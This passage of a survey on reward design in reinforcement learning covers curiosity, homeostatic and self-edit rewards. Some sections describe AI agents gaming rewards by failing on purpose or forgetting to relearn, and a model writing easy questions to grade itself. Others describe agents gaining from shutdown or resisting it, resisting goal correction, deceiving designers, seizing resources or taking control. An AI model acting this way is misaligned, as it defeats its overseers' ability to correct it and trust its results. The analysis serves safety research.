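Singh and colleagues made this idea precise by separating fitness from reward. Fitness is the designer's score for the agent's whole lifetime, and reward is what the agent learns from. For a particular agent, the optimal reward function is

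r* = the r that maximizes E[F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r)]

where F is fitness and E is the average over the environments that the agent might face. If the candidates include a reward for fitness itself, the best candidate can never do worse than that one. What has to be tested is whether it does better.

Their test used a 6×6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. After that the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent is hungry except for one step after each meal, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

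Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, and none depended on the agent's location. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half.

In the second condition, the best reward function gave the agent 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with only one open. A hungry agent lost 0.01 when a box was half-open and 0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box was better than doing nothing. The agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes and was ready when the food appeared. In the condition with food throughout, the best function gave a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box.

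The agent with the best function also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which usually took less time than waiting for one box to close. An agent rewarded only according to whether it had just eaten tended to stay near one box. Some of the 54,000 functions rewarded opening boxes so much that agents kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

The result is good evidence that a designer shouldn't always reward only the goal. It is weaker evidence about internal states, because the useful addition to the reward depended on the boxes, which are outside the agent. The agent's hunger mainly identified the steps on which it had eaten, and an observer could have found those by watching it eat.

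A shaping reward would not have worked as well here, because its influence fades as the agent learns, and the agent had to keep playing for 10,000 steps before there was anything to eat. Singh and colleagues accept that, in an unchanging world, an agent with enough time and a good enough learning algorithm could learn the best policy from a simple reward for fitness.

### Agents with limited computation

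If a reward helps by compensating for an agent's limitations, it should help less as those limitations disappear. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They use "internal reward" to mean whatever reward the designer gives the agent, as opposed to the designer's own goal, so not all of their internal rewards depend on internal states.

They began with the bird and the three corridors described in the previous section, but let the bird see the worm. They varied the limit on how many steps it could plan ahead from 0 to 9, and added the same reward for novel actions as before. The added reward didn't help birds that planned 0 steps ahead, which acted at random whatever their reward was, or birds that planned 8 or more steps ahead, which could always find a route to the worm. It helped birds between these extremes a great deal, and some of them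 did as well as birds that planned two steps further without it.

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again and also tested a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked. In two further experiments, the agent had an incorrect model of its world. In one, the agent could not tell which of two positions it occupied inside a dark room. In the other, a fan blew it away from the food, but in its model, its movements did not depend on where the food was. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

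| Problem | Random movement | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 (tracks checked corridors) |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 (avoids the dark room) |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 (avoids the fan) |

The result in the first row partly answers a question left open by the earlier bird experiment. In that experiment, a reward for novelty made up for much of the missing memory, but a bird with the memory did considerably better. The bird in the first row learned a model of its world that helped it keep track of the corridors. But it could only move and eat, so the result doesn't show whether a bird could learn to choose what to remember.

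In the dark room and fan experiments, the best reward included a large penalty for entering situations that the agent's model had recently predicted badly. This penalty depends on an internal state, the model's error, and it taught the agent to avoid the dark room or the fan. It also worked in places it had not been tuned for. In the fan problem, the agent earned 78.2 with the reward tuned for the dark room, close to the 80.6 it earned with the reward tuned for the fan. A designer who knew about the dark room could have penalized that location directly, but that penalty would have been useless in the fan problem.

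This is a stronger argument for internal-state rewards than the boxes experiment, because the agent's errors can reveal a problem whose location the designer doesn't know. But Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no relevant limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal, so the advantage may not last.

Choosing a different reward is also risky. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) shows that rewarding a useful step as if it were a goal can lead to the worst possible policy. In a version with invented numbers, an agent waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a reward of 100 before starting again. Each cycle takes about 102 steps, so the agent averages about 0.97 per step. If the designer instead gives the intermediate state a reward of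 5 because it leads to the goal, an agent that stays there receives 5 per step, compared with about 1.03 for completing the cycle. Under the original reward, staying there yields −1 per step.

Van Roy describes an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge that learned its reward from people's choices between short clips of play. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top. He attributes this to the learned reward, which made progress toward the key valuable in itself.

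Singh and colleagues avoided this problem because they judged each candidate reward by how many meals the agent ate, so any reward that left the agent stuck scored badly. A designer who cannot run thousands of lifetimes and count the meals doesn't have that protection.

### Needs that can be satisfied as a safety measure

Under most reward functions, the agent never has enough. For example, a hundred cans are always worth more than 99. AI safety researchers worry about what a very capable agent would do with such a reward, and their standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A homeostatic need is different because too much is as bad as too little, as with the meal at an energy of 9.

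Roland Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) (the second name is an account name) argue in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that designers should give AI systems many goals of this kind. They propose a reward of the form

R = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where each goal i has a target and a weight wᵢ. The squares lead the agent to attend to whichever goal is furthest from its target. Suppose one goal is 6 units short, another is 1 unit short, and their weights are equal. One unit of progress is worth 11 on the first and 1 on the second. With goals whose rewards simply grew in proportion, the agent might put all its effort into the easiest one and ignore the others.

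They expect such an agent to stop working when its goals are met, and to be less inclined to behave in extreme ways or resist interruption. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built benchmarks for testing agents on homeostasis, diminishing returns and sharing resources with other agents.

The argument about interruption depends on how the designer scores the time after a shutdown. The reward above is never positive, so if the agent receives 0 at every step after it is switched off, it gains by being switched off whenever it expects to miss a target. If the designer keeps counting missed targets after the shutdown, the agent gains by preventing it. Bounded goals alone therefore do not determine which behavior the agent will learn.

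A more serious objection is that an agent can go to extremes to make sure that its needs stay satisfied. Suppose an agent is at its energy set point, but at each step there is a 1% chance that its supply will fail and its drive will be 100 for that step. Its expected loss is 1 a step. Reducing the risk to 0.1% lowers this by 0.9, reducing it to 0.01% lowers it by another 0.09, and the next tenfold reduction lowers it by 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if adding protection had no downside, the agent would keep adding more. An agent that is supposed to keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could build a fortress around the bin for the same reason. Homeostatic agents are good at avoiding cold because they can prepare for it, but the same ability can lead them to take these extreme precautions.

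A penalty for effort would stop the agent at some point, because the next gain would be too small to justify the work. But a capable agent might avoid the penalty by building a second agent that doesn't have it, and letting that one build the fortress. Pihlakas replies that the second agent's side effects could harm the first agent's other goals, and that diminishing returns should apply to protective measures too. He regards homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. His reply works only for kinds of damage that the designer has accounted for in the goals, because the agent loses no reward for causing any other kind.

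Training may give an AI system wants that its developers didn't intend, and some of these may take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying them so that the system has less reason to act against its developers. According to the paper, this is likely to be most useful with a system that largely wants to help, but it could make a system try less hard or leave more ambitious unwanted goals in control of its behavior. The paper also considers the approach unlikely to work indefinitely, because AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control even if their unintended wants took few resources to satisfy.

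## Rewards that depend on how learning is going

Unlike hunger, which eating relieves, curiosity shifts from one thing to another. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (2007), describe a toddler who pushes a toy car around, bangs it on the floor to make a noise, loses interest, and then starts tearing up a magazine. They propose that a child seeks learning progress, which they define as a fall in the child's prediction errors. On this account, the car becomes boring when the child has little left to learn from it.

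Learning progress is one of the internal states Sutton and Barto had in mind when they wrote that reward could help an agent control its cognitive architecture. The difficult part for a designer is deciding exactly what to reward. The learning algorithm doesn't have to be new. Barto quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published designs for curious agents in 1991, as saying that the mechanism for ordinary goals also works for curiosity and boredom.

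### Prediction error and learning progress

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and the observation. The main alternative is to reward the fall in error:

r = error before − error now

Suppose an agent can choose between three activities. It has already mastered the first, it can learn the second with practice, and the third is predicting something random, such as the toss of a fair coin. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, an agent that predicts 0.5 for every toss is always off by 0.5.

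| | Mastered | Learnable | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on first attempt | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Error on second attempt | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Error on third attempt | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Progress, first to second | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Progress, second to third | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error starts with the learnable activity, which gives rewards of 0.80 and then 0.60. Once its error there falls to 0.45, the coin gives a higher reward, so the agent switches to the coin, even though the learnable activity is the only one it could still learn from. Its error on that activity then stays at 0.45 because it has stopped practicing, and it has no reason to go back.

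When the agent is rewarded for progress, the coin gives no reward, and the learnable activity gives a reward of 0.20 and then 0.15. The agent keeps practicing until its error stops falling, and then any other activity it can still learn becomes more attractive.

Some psychologists thought that people prefer a moderate amount of novelty, and Oudeyer and Kaplan give a formula for this preference too. The reward is highest when the error equals a chosen target and falls as the error moves away from it. This doesn't solve the problem, because with a target of 0.5 the coin earns the highest possible reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan also object that the designer has to guess the target, and that one target may not suit every activity.

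### Agents in front of a television

Researchers call the attraction of noise the "noisy TV" problem. Burda and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent had to find a goal in a simulated maze, and a reward for prediction error encouraged it to explore. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when training went on long enough.

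In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) tested a reward for learning progress. A simulated robot could make sounds of different pitches near a toy and had to predict how far away the toy would be. One range of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, another made it stop, and a third made it move at random. The robot concentrated first on the sounds that brought the toy to it, then on those that stopped it. It largely ignored the sounds that made the toy move at random, as expected from the three-activity example.

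Prediction error can still be a useful reward where there is little noise. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, trained agents on 18 Atari games with no reward except the difference between what a model of the game predicted and what happened. They report better performance than earlier methods in many of their tests. Most of what happens on an Atari screen follows fixed rules, though, so high error there usually means there is something the agent could learn.

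Santana and colleagues also review attempts to make rewards for error more selective. One method, by Pathak and colleagues (2017), ignores aspects of the environment that don't affect the agent. It would ignore leaves blowing in the wind, but it is less likely to ignore a television with a remote control, because the agent's actions change the picture.

A later method by Pathak and colleagues (2019) trains several models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. Three models might at first predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for a coin toss, where heads is 1 and tails is 0. After enough tosses all three predict about 0.5, so the reward disappears, even though each prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every toss.

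The same error can also be a reason to stay away. In the previous section's dark room and fan experiments, penalizing error worked well because the agents' models could never improve. A designer who rewards or penalizes error is guessing whether the agent can reduce it, while a reward for progress measures this directly.

### How to measure progress

Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that comparing an agent's error now with its error a moment ago gives a misleading measure of progress when the agent changes what it is looking at. Suppose a robot has been trying to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, with an error of 0.50, and then turns to a white wall, with an error of 0.05. Its error has fallen by 0.45 even though it has learned nothing.

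They describe two ways around this. One, which they attribute to Schmidhuber, is to compare the agent's error on an event before and after it learns from that event. This avoids the comparison between the leaf and the wall, but in a simple case it brings back the problem of noise. Suppose the agent moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each outcome. It predicts a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and it raises its prediction to 0.55. Its error on that toss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, which earns a reward of 0.05. Every later toss earns a similar reward.

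For this agent the reward is always a tenth of the error, so it ranks activities exactly as a reward for error does. At an error of 0.45, the learnable activity earns 0.045, which is still less than the coin earns. The designer could fix this by testing the updated prediction on new events, or by having the agent learn less from each toss as it sees more of them.

The other method, from Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, groups similar situations and tracks the average error in each group over time. The agent's reward is the group's earlier average minus its recent one. Leaves and walls fall into different groups, so the method doesn't compare their errors. It does compare errors on different coin tosses, so it rewards the agent only for learning that carries over from one toss to the next.

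Average errors still vary by chance, which matters if the designer rewards gains and ignores losses. Suppose the agent must predict each toss, with an error of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. In a quarter of pairs of consecutive tosses, the first prediction is wrong and the second is right, which looks like a gain of 1. If losses are ignored, the agent earns an average of 0.25 per toss, more than the 0.15 it was earning from the learnable activity. Comparing averages of ten tosses reduces this to about 0.09, and averages of a hundred reduce it to about 0.03. If losses count as much as gains, the average reward is zero for any number of tosses.

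### Forgetting in order to relearn

Ignoring losses creates a bigger problem if the agent can forget. Suppose an agent reduces its error on some skill from 0.45 to 0.25 and earns 0.20. If it then forgets the skill and its error returns to 0.45, it can earn another 0.20 by learning the skill again. With a discount rate of 0.9, and one step each for learning and forgetting, repeating this forever is worth about 1.05, compared with 0.20 for learning the skill once and keeping it.

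If the agent loses 0.20 when it forgets and the designer doesn't discount rewards, each cycle adds up to zero, so the agent neither gains nor loses by forgetting. With discounting, the endless cycle is worth about 0.11, so the agent does better to keep the skill.

The algebra is the same as for hunger, with error in place of drive. With discounting, the best policy is therefore to reduce the error quickly and keep it low. This holds only if the designer measures the same errors throughout and counts every rise.

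In practice, a designer might miss some of the rises in error. An agent might forget one skill while practicing another, and nobody will notice until it tries the first skill again. If the system kept its old records, it penalizes the agent for the loss at that point. If it starts a new record each time the agent returns to a skill, it rewards the agent for relearning the skill but never penalizes it for forgetting.

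Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe rewards for progress in reaching goals, where the reward is how much closer the agent gets to a goal than on its last attempt. An agent could earn this reward without forgetting anything, by failing on purpose and then succeeding. If only gains count, it could do this indefinitely with a skill it mastered long ago.

Penalizing losses has a disadvantage, however. Suppose someone rearranges the furniture in one room of a robot's home, raising the robot's error there by 0.20. If the robot visits the room, it loses 0.20 and, a step later, earns 0.20 by learning the new layout, which is worth 0.18 after discounting, so it does slightly better by never visiting. A designer who wants the robot to check old knowledge could reward the size of any change in error, up or down, but then an agent that can forget would earn 0.40 from every cycle of forgetting and relearning.

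The better solution is to test the agent on all its skills at regular intervals, whether or not it chooses to practice them. The agent then loses reward when it loses a skill, even if it avoids practicing that skill, and it can recover the reward only by relearning the skill. This requires more testing, and it works only for skills the designer has thought to test.

### Agents that set their own goals

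In Oudeyer and Kaplan's design for goals, an agent chooses a goal at a higher level and actions that might achieve it at a lower level. They describe choosing a goal as a mental action. A reward for progress can teach an agent to choose goals well, which makes it a good example of what Sutton and Barto had in mind. An external reward could also teach this, but learning could be slow, as with memory, because the benefit of practice may come much later.

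Measuring progress takes many attempts when there are many possible goals. An agent with 10,000 goals that needs 20 attempts at each to estimate its progress has to make 200,000 attempts before it can choose well, and by then the early estimates are out of date. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses this for agents built on language models. It uses the agent's own language model to learn which goals are related in meaning, so that progress on one goal also changes the estimate for similar goals. For instance, an agent getting better at growing carrots is probably getting better at growing potatoes. According to the paper, an agent that used these estimates to choose what to practice mastered every goal in a large set, while earlier methods either struggled with large sets or needed experts to sort the goals into categories.

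Using learning progress to choose which goals an agent practices is fairly safe if a separate, external reward depends on whether the agent achieves them. The part of the system that attempts the goals then has no incentive to fail on purpose, because it earns nothing for improving.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) base the reward on difficulty instead of progress. One language model writes programming problems and solves them, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers. For writing a problem, the model earns 1 minus its average success rate at solving it, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. A problem solved one time in eight earns 0.875, and one solved half the time earns 0.5. The model also earns a reward for solving a problem correctly.

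Difficulty is easier to measure than progress, because it requires only several attempts at one moment and no record of earlier performance. But a difficult problem may not be learnable. If a program printed the result of a coin toss, the solver would be right half the time however long it trained, and the problem would keep earning 0.5. *Absolute Zero* rules out this example by accepting only programs that give the same output every time. Such a program can still be unpredictable in practice. If it reported whether the result of a long scrambled calculation was odd or even, a solver that guessed would again be right half the time.

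Rewarding difficulty also fails to discourage forgetting. When the solver masters a problem, the problem's writer stops earning reward for it. If the solver later forgets how to do it and succeeds only a quarter of the time, the writer again earns 0.75 for the same kind of problem. The solver's own reward does discourage forgetting, since the solver earns more by remembering.

### A language model that writes its own training data

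An agent that chooses which problem to work on influences what it learns only indirectly. It can have more direct control by choosing the changes to its own network. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained language models to do this with a method called SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the originals.

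In the main experiment, the model has to learn the contents of a passage well enough to answer questions without seeing it. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. A training program updates the model on this text. If θ stands for the numbers that make up the model and SE is the self-edit, the result is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT is ordinary training on example text.
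3. The updated model answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. Its score on the questions determines the reward for the self-edit.
5. The training program goes back to the original model, θ, and trains it to write more self-edits like the ones that earned a reward.

The basic reward is 1 if the self-edit improves the model's performance and 0 otherwise. Zweiger and colleagues had the model write five self-edits for each of 50 passages, tested each self-edit three times, and trained the model on the best one for each passage. They did this twice. They had also tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but found the training unstable.

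The reward for a self-edit depends on the model that learns from it, because notes that help one version of the model may not help the next. Zweiger and colleagues therefore include the model's parameters, θ, in the state of the decision problem, just as thirst must be part of the state when reward depends on thirst. The model doesn't have access to θ, so it chooses a self-edit from the passage alone. To keep the rewards accurate, the researchers measured them on the current version of the model instead of reusing old results.

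The table shows the percentage of questions that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly. In the right-hand column, it learned from 200 passages at once.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

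Rereading the passage hardly helped. Notes helped a good deal, and training the model to write better notes added another 7.3 points for single passages. There, the trained model's notes beat those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by 0.7 points, but with 974 questions that lead could easily be chance. The lead of 4.4 points with 200 passages is more convincing. Part of the benefit of training probably came from length, since the trained model wrote more detailed notes. But when the researchers asked for longer notes from the start, training still improved the results by a similar amount.

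In a second experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved puzzles by working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another from a few example pairs. Here a self-edit was a set of choices about training, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples, how large each update should be and how many times to repeat the data. This matches almost exactly Barto's example of an internal action, adjusting a processing parameter. After SEAL training, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles without an update and all of them with a configuration designed by humans. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

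SEAL is strong evidence that an external reward can teach an agent to control its own learning through an internal action, the self-edit. It is weaker evidence for internal-state rewards, since the score depends only on the model's answers to questions that somebody else wrote. No version of the experiment computed a reward from the network itself, so the results don't show whether such a reward would have worked better or worse.

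Zweiger and colleagues also tested what happens when the updates accumulate. They updated the model on a series of passages, retesting it after each update on all the earlier ones. Its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The training reward didn't penalize this because it covered only the passage the model had just read. Suppose an update raises the score on a new passage by 0.15 but lowers the scores on ten old ones by 0.02 each. The self-edit still earns a reward of 1, even though the total change is −0.05.

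A reward that ignores drops in performance could in principle encourage a model to forget and relearn, but SEAL's training gives it little opportunity. Step 5 discards the trial update, so a self-edit can't damage the model in a way that makes the next one look good. That protection would disappear if developers applied the same reward to a model that kept all its updates. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing drops in performance on earlier tasks, which would help with both problems.

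SEAL needs questions for every passage, and most text doesn't come with any, so the SEAL paper also proposes that the model could write its own while it can still see the passage. This suggestion is riskier because the model would then control both its training and its test. Unless something else checked the questions, it could get a high score by writing easy ones, much as the self-grading models in an earlier section got high scores by giving themselves high grades.

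The range of possible self-edits could also grow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself to perform better. In principle this includes code that changes the software around the model or how the model works when it answers a question, but both studies limit the model to producing training data and training settings. Computing time is another limit for now. Each trial in SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of training on passages took 750 trials and about six hours on two high-end processors.

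### Changing the data that comes next

In SEAL, the passages come from a fixed collection, so nothing the model writes affects which passage it gets next. Many deployed systems do affect their future data. For example, a system that recommends news articles can change what its readers like, and it then learns from those readers.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. A designer might hope to prevent a learner from doing this deliberately by rewarding it only for immediate results. The paper shows that this can fail when a second training process, an outer loop, selects among learners by their performance over a longer period.

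In an invented example, a news recommender can show its readers either a varied or a narrow selection of articles each day. With a varied selection, it predicts 70% of their clicks. A narrow selection lowers that day's accuracy by 2 percentage points, but it also narrows the readers' interests, which raises the next day's accuracy by 10 points.

| Selection | Effect on today's accuracy | Effect on tomorrow's accuracy | Long-run accuracy |
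|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Narrow | −2 points | +10 points | 78% |

A learner that maximizes only today's reward chooses the varied selection every time. Suppose the company runs many copies of the recommender, each with its own readers, and every month replaces the least accurate copies with copies of the most accurate. Any recommender that happens to choose narrow selections will reach 78% accuracy and spread. The monthly replacement therefore favors changing the readers, even though the learner's own reward never did.

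Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simple game with the same structure, in which one action gave a larger immediate reward and the other improved the rewards available at the next step. Learners rewarded for immediate results sometimes learned to choose the second action when an outer loop copied the more successful learners. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving the learners between environments. In the news example, each recommender would get a different group of readers every day. A recommender that narrowed its readers' interests would then lose 2 points, and the benefit would go to whichever recommender had those readers next.

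This remedy requires several similar environments, and the learners must not be able to benefit by acting together. If every recommender narrowed its readers' interests, each would inherit narrow readers and they would all reach 78%. The outer loop wouldn't favor narrowing, because a recommender that switched to varied selections would do 2 points better than the rest.

An agent with a curiosity reward can have the same incentive. An agent rewarded for error could make its surroundings more chaotic, and one rewarded for progress could arrange a steady supply of easy things to learn. This incentive doesn't require an outer loop, because any agent that values future rewards already has a reason to influence what it will encounter later.

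### Does curiosity make alignment harder?

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes says that curiosity makes an AI harder to align, even though it isn't a behaviorist reward. He hopes that some rewards that depend on an AI's thoughts will make it safer, but curiosity shows that a reward doesn't do this just by depending on internal states.

He gives his reason in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI. An AI may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. His example is an AI so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them.

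Whether the example works depends on the reward. An agent that guesses each digit of π before calculating it will be wrong about nine times out of ten, however many digits it has seen. If the reward is based on error, the digits will keep producing reward, as a noisy television does, and more computers would bring more of it. A reward for progress gives the agent almost nothing, because its guesses don't improve. If it worked out a method for predicting the digits, it would get some reward for that and then no more.

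But Byrnes imagines a harder case in *Two subsystems*, an earlier chapter. An AI runs Rule 110, a very simple program that produces complicated patterns, and finds deeper and deeper patterns forever while ignoring the physical world. If there is always another pattern to learn, the AI keeps getting rewarded for progress. Such a reward favors what the agent can learn over what it can't, whether or not the knowledge is useful.

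An agent can also earn only a limited amount of progress reward from any one subject, since its error can't fall below zero. That limits how much time it will spend on π, but also gives it a reason to keep looking for new subjects. A very capable agent might want more computers and laboratories for that purpose, and could come into conflict with people who wanted them for something else.

Giving curiosity a small weight may not control this, because a weight that is safe for one version of the agent may not be safe for a more capable one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step for its assigned work, and a curiosity reward of four times the fall in its error. If exploring reduces its error by 0.1 per step, the curiosity reward is 0.4 and the agent does its work. If it later becomes a better researcher and exploring reduces its error by 0.3 per step, the curiosity reward is 1.2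 and the agent abandons its work.

Elon Musk, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, has argued nearly the opposite, that a curious AI would favor humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". An AI rewarded for progress would have some reason to keep people around while it was still learning from them, but it would lose interest as it came to understand them, as the toddler did with the car. Musk's argument also gives such an AI no reason to treat people well, and it might learn more from people in unusual situations, such as disasters and wars, than from people living ordinary lives.

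Byrnes thinks that an AI needs curiosity early in training, when it knows nothing about the world, but that designers can probably turn it off later. A knowledgeable AI that is trying to invent a better solar cell will seek information anyway, because it has learned that information helps. He expects that turning curiosity off at that stage would eventually improve the AI's performance.

The experiments in the previous sections fit the first half of this view. A reward for novelty greatly helped the simulated birds, except those that could plan far enough ahead. But these were tiny problems, and they don't show how much an advanced AI would still benefit from curiosity.

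*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* considers the related question of whether a smart AI without curiosity would add it to itself. One argument that it would assumes that an AI must either enjoy discovery or have no interest in learning. Byrnes's solar cell example provides a third possibility, an AI that investigates things when it expects the answer to be useful. This AI has no reason to keep calculating digits of π once they stop helping with solar cells, while an AI that values discovery for its own sake does. That difference is the best support for Byrnes's claim that a curiosity reward adds to the danger.

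The main difficulty with his plan is timing, as he acknowledges. Designers might have to use trial and error to find the right moment to turn curiosity off, and he doesn't know how they could do that safely with AIs that might be trying to deceive them. Even after they turn off the reward, the agent's value function will still assign a high value to exploring until further experience corrects it. If the agent has come to want discovery for its own sake, it has a reason to prevent that correction. Byrnes argues more generally that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

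Nobody has tested this argument on an AI capable enough for it to matter. The small experiments show the first step, in which a reward for exploring draws an agent away from its task, as the television did in the maze. The researchers there could see the problem and change the reward, but Byrnes worries about an agent that could stop them.

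## Learning to control memory, attention and thinking time

Curiosity influences what an agent looks for. The agent also has to handle the information it receives, by storing it, ignoring it, recalling it later or thinking about it for longer. A designer can make each of these an internal action that the learning algorithm trains in the same way as an outward one.

An agent controls its architecture in Sutton and Barto's sense if it has internal actions and learns from reward which ones to take. They expect that making reward depend on internal states will allow this control, so what each system's reward depends on also matters.

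### Learning what to keep in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person or animal holds in mind for immediate use, such as a phone number while dialing it. Todd, Niv and Cohen (2008), in *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement*, modeled how the brain might learn to use it. Their simulated agent has a fixed number of memory slots, and each slot holds one past observation. A "motor actor" chooses the agent's outward actions, a "gating actor" for each slot controls what the slot holds, and a "critic" learns the value function. Each step works as follows:

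1. All the actors receive the agent's internal state, which consists of the current observation and the contents of the slots.
2. The motor actor chooses an outward action. Each gating actor chooses either to keep what is in its slot or to replace it with the current observation.
3. The agent receives a reward and a new observation, and the slots change as the gating actors chose.
4. The critic computes a prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the old and new internal states.
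5. The prediction error adjusts the critic's values and the preferences of every actor.

This prediction error measures how much better things went than the critic expected, unlike the errors in the previous section, which were about what the agent would observe. With the model's γ of 0.94, the error is 0.41 if the old state had a value of 2, the reward is 1 and the new state has a value of 1.5. A positive error makes recent choices more likely, whether they were to press a button or to store an observation. Todd and colleagues link this signal to brief bursts and dips in dopamine.

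When a gating actor keeps an old item, it doesn't store the current observation in its slot, so this choice is also a simple kind of attention. The model has no separate recall action because the contents of every slot are always part of the state. An agent with a much larger memory would need a recall action to choose which stored item to bring back.

A reward often arrives several steps after the choice that made it possible, so the model keeps a fading record of its choices, called an eligibility trace. Suppose a gating actor is equally likely to keep or replace an item, and it stores a cue that leads to a correct answer five steps later. The trace starts at 1 minus the probability of the choice, which is 0.5 here. At each step it is multiplied by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long credit lasts. With λ at 0.9, the trace is about 0.22 after five steps. If the prediction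 error is then 1, the model's learning rate of 0.1 raises the preference for storing the cue by about 0.022 and lowers the preference for keeping the old item by the same amount. The chance of storing the cue next time rises from 50% to about 51%.

Todd and colleagues tested the model on a task called 12-AX, which requires remembering two symbols at once. The agent sees a series of symbols (1, 2, A, B, C, X, Y and Z) and answers L or R to each. The right answer to X is R if the last digit was 1 and the most recent of the letters A, B and C was A. The right answer to Y is R if the last digit was 2 and the most recent of those letters was B. In all other cases the right answer is L. A correct answer to X or Y earns a reward of 1, any other correct answer earns 0.25, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

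The table shows what an agent that has mastered the task would do with a short, invented series.

| Symbol | First slot | Second slot | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store 1 | Empty | L | 0.25 |
| B | Keep 1 | Store B | L | 0.25 |
| Y | Keep 1 | Keep B | L | 1 |
| 2 | Store 2 | Keep B | L | 0.25 |
| Y | Keep 2 | Keep B | R | 1 |

The two Ys need different answers, and only the digit in the first slot distinguishes them. Nobody tells the agent to use one slot for digits and the other for letters, so the gating actors have to learn this from the rewards.

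With two slots and λ between 0 and 1, the model learned the best possible policy, averaged over 40 training runs of 20 million steps each. With λ at 0, it did only slightly better than the best agent without a memory. The trace then disappears after one step, so credit for storing a cue has to come through the critic's values. Early in training, storing a cue doesn't raise those values, because the motor actor hasn't yet learned to use the cue. With λ at 1, the model did even worse, since credit for old choices lasted too long for a method that updates its policy at every step.

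The 12-AX task comes from O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*. They wanted to explain how the brain decides what to do with its working memory without assuming a "homunculus", a little person in the head who makes the decisions. In an earlier gating model, which Todd and colleagues describe, the brain had a single memory that changed with each burst of dopamine. O'Reilly and Frank's model has several slots that can change separately, so an agent can replace a letter while keeping a digit. The model treats updating a slot as another action for the brain to learn.

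O'Reilly and Frank's model includes more biological detail than the later model by Todd and colleagues, but it combines several learning methods, which makes it hard to tell how much reward contributes. Todd and colleagues removed almost everything except reinforcement learning and showed that, contrary to earlier claims, it was enough for this task.

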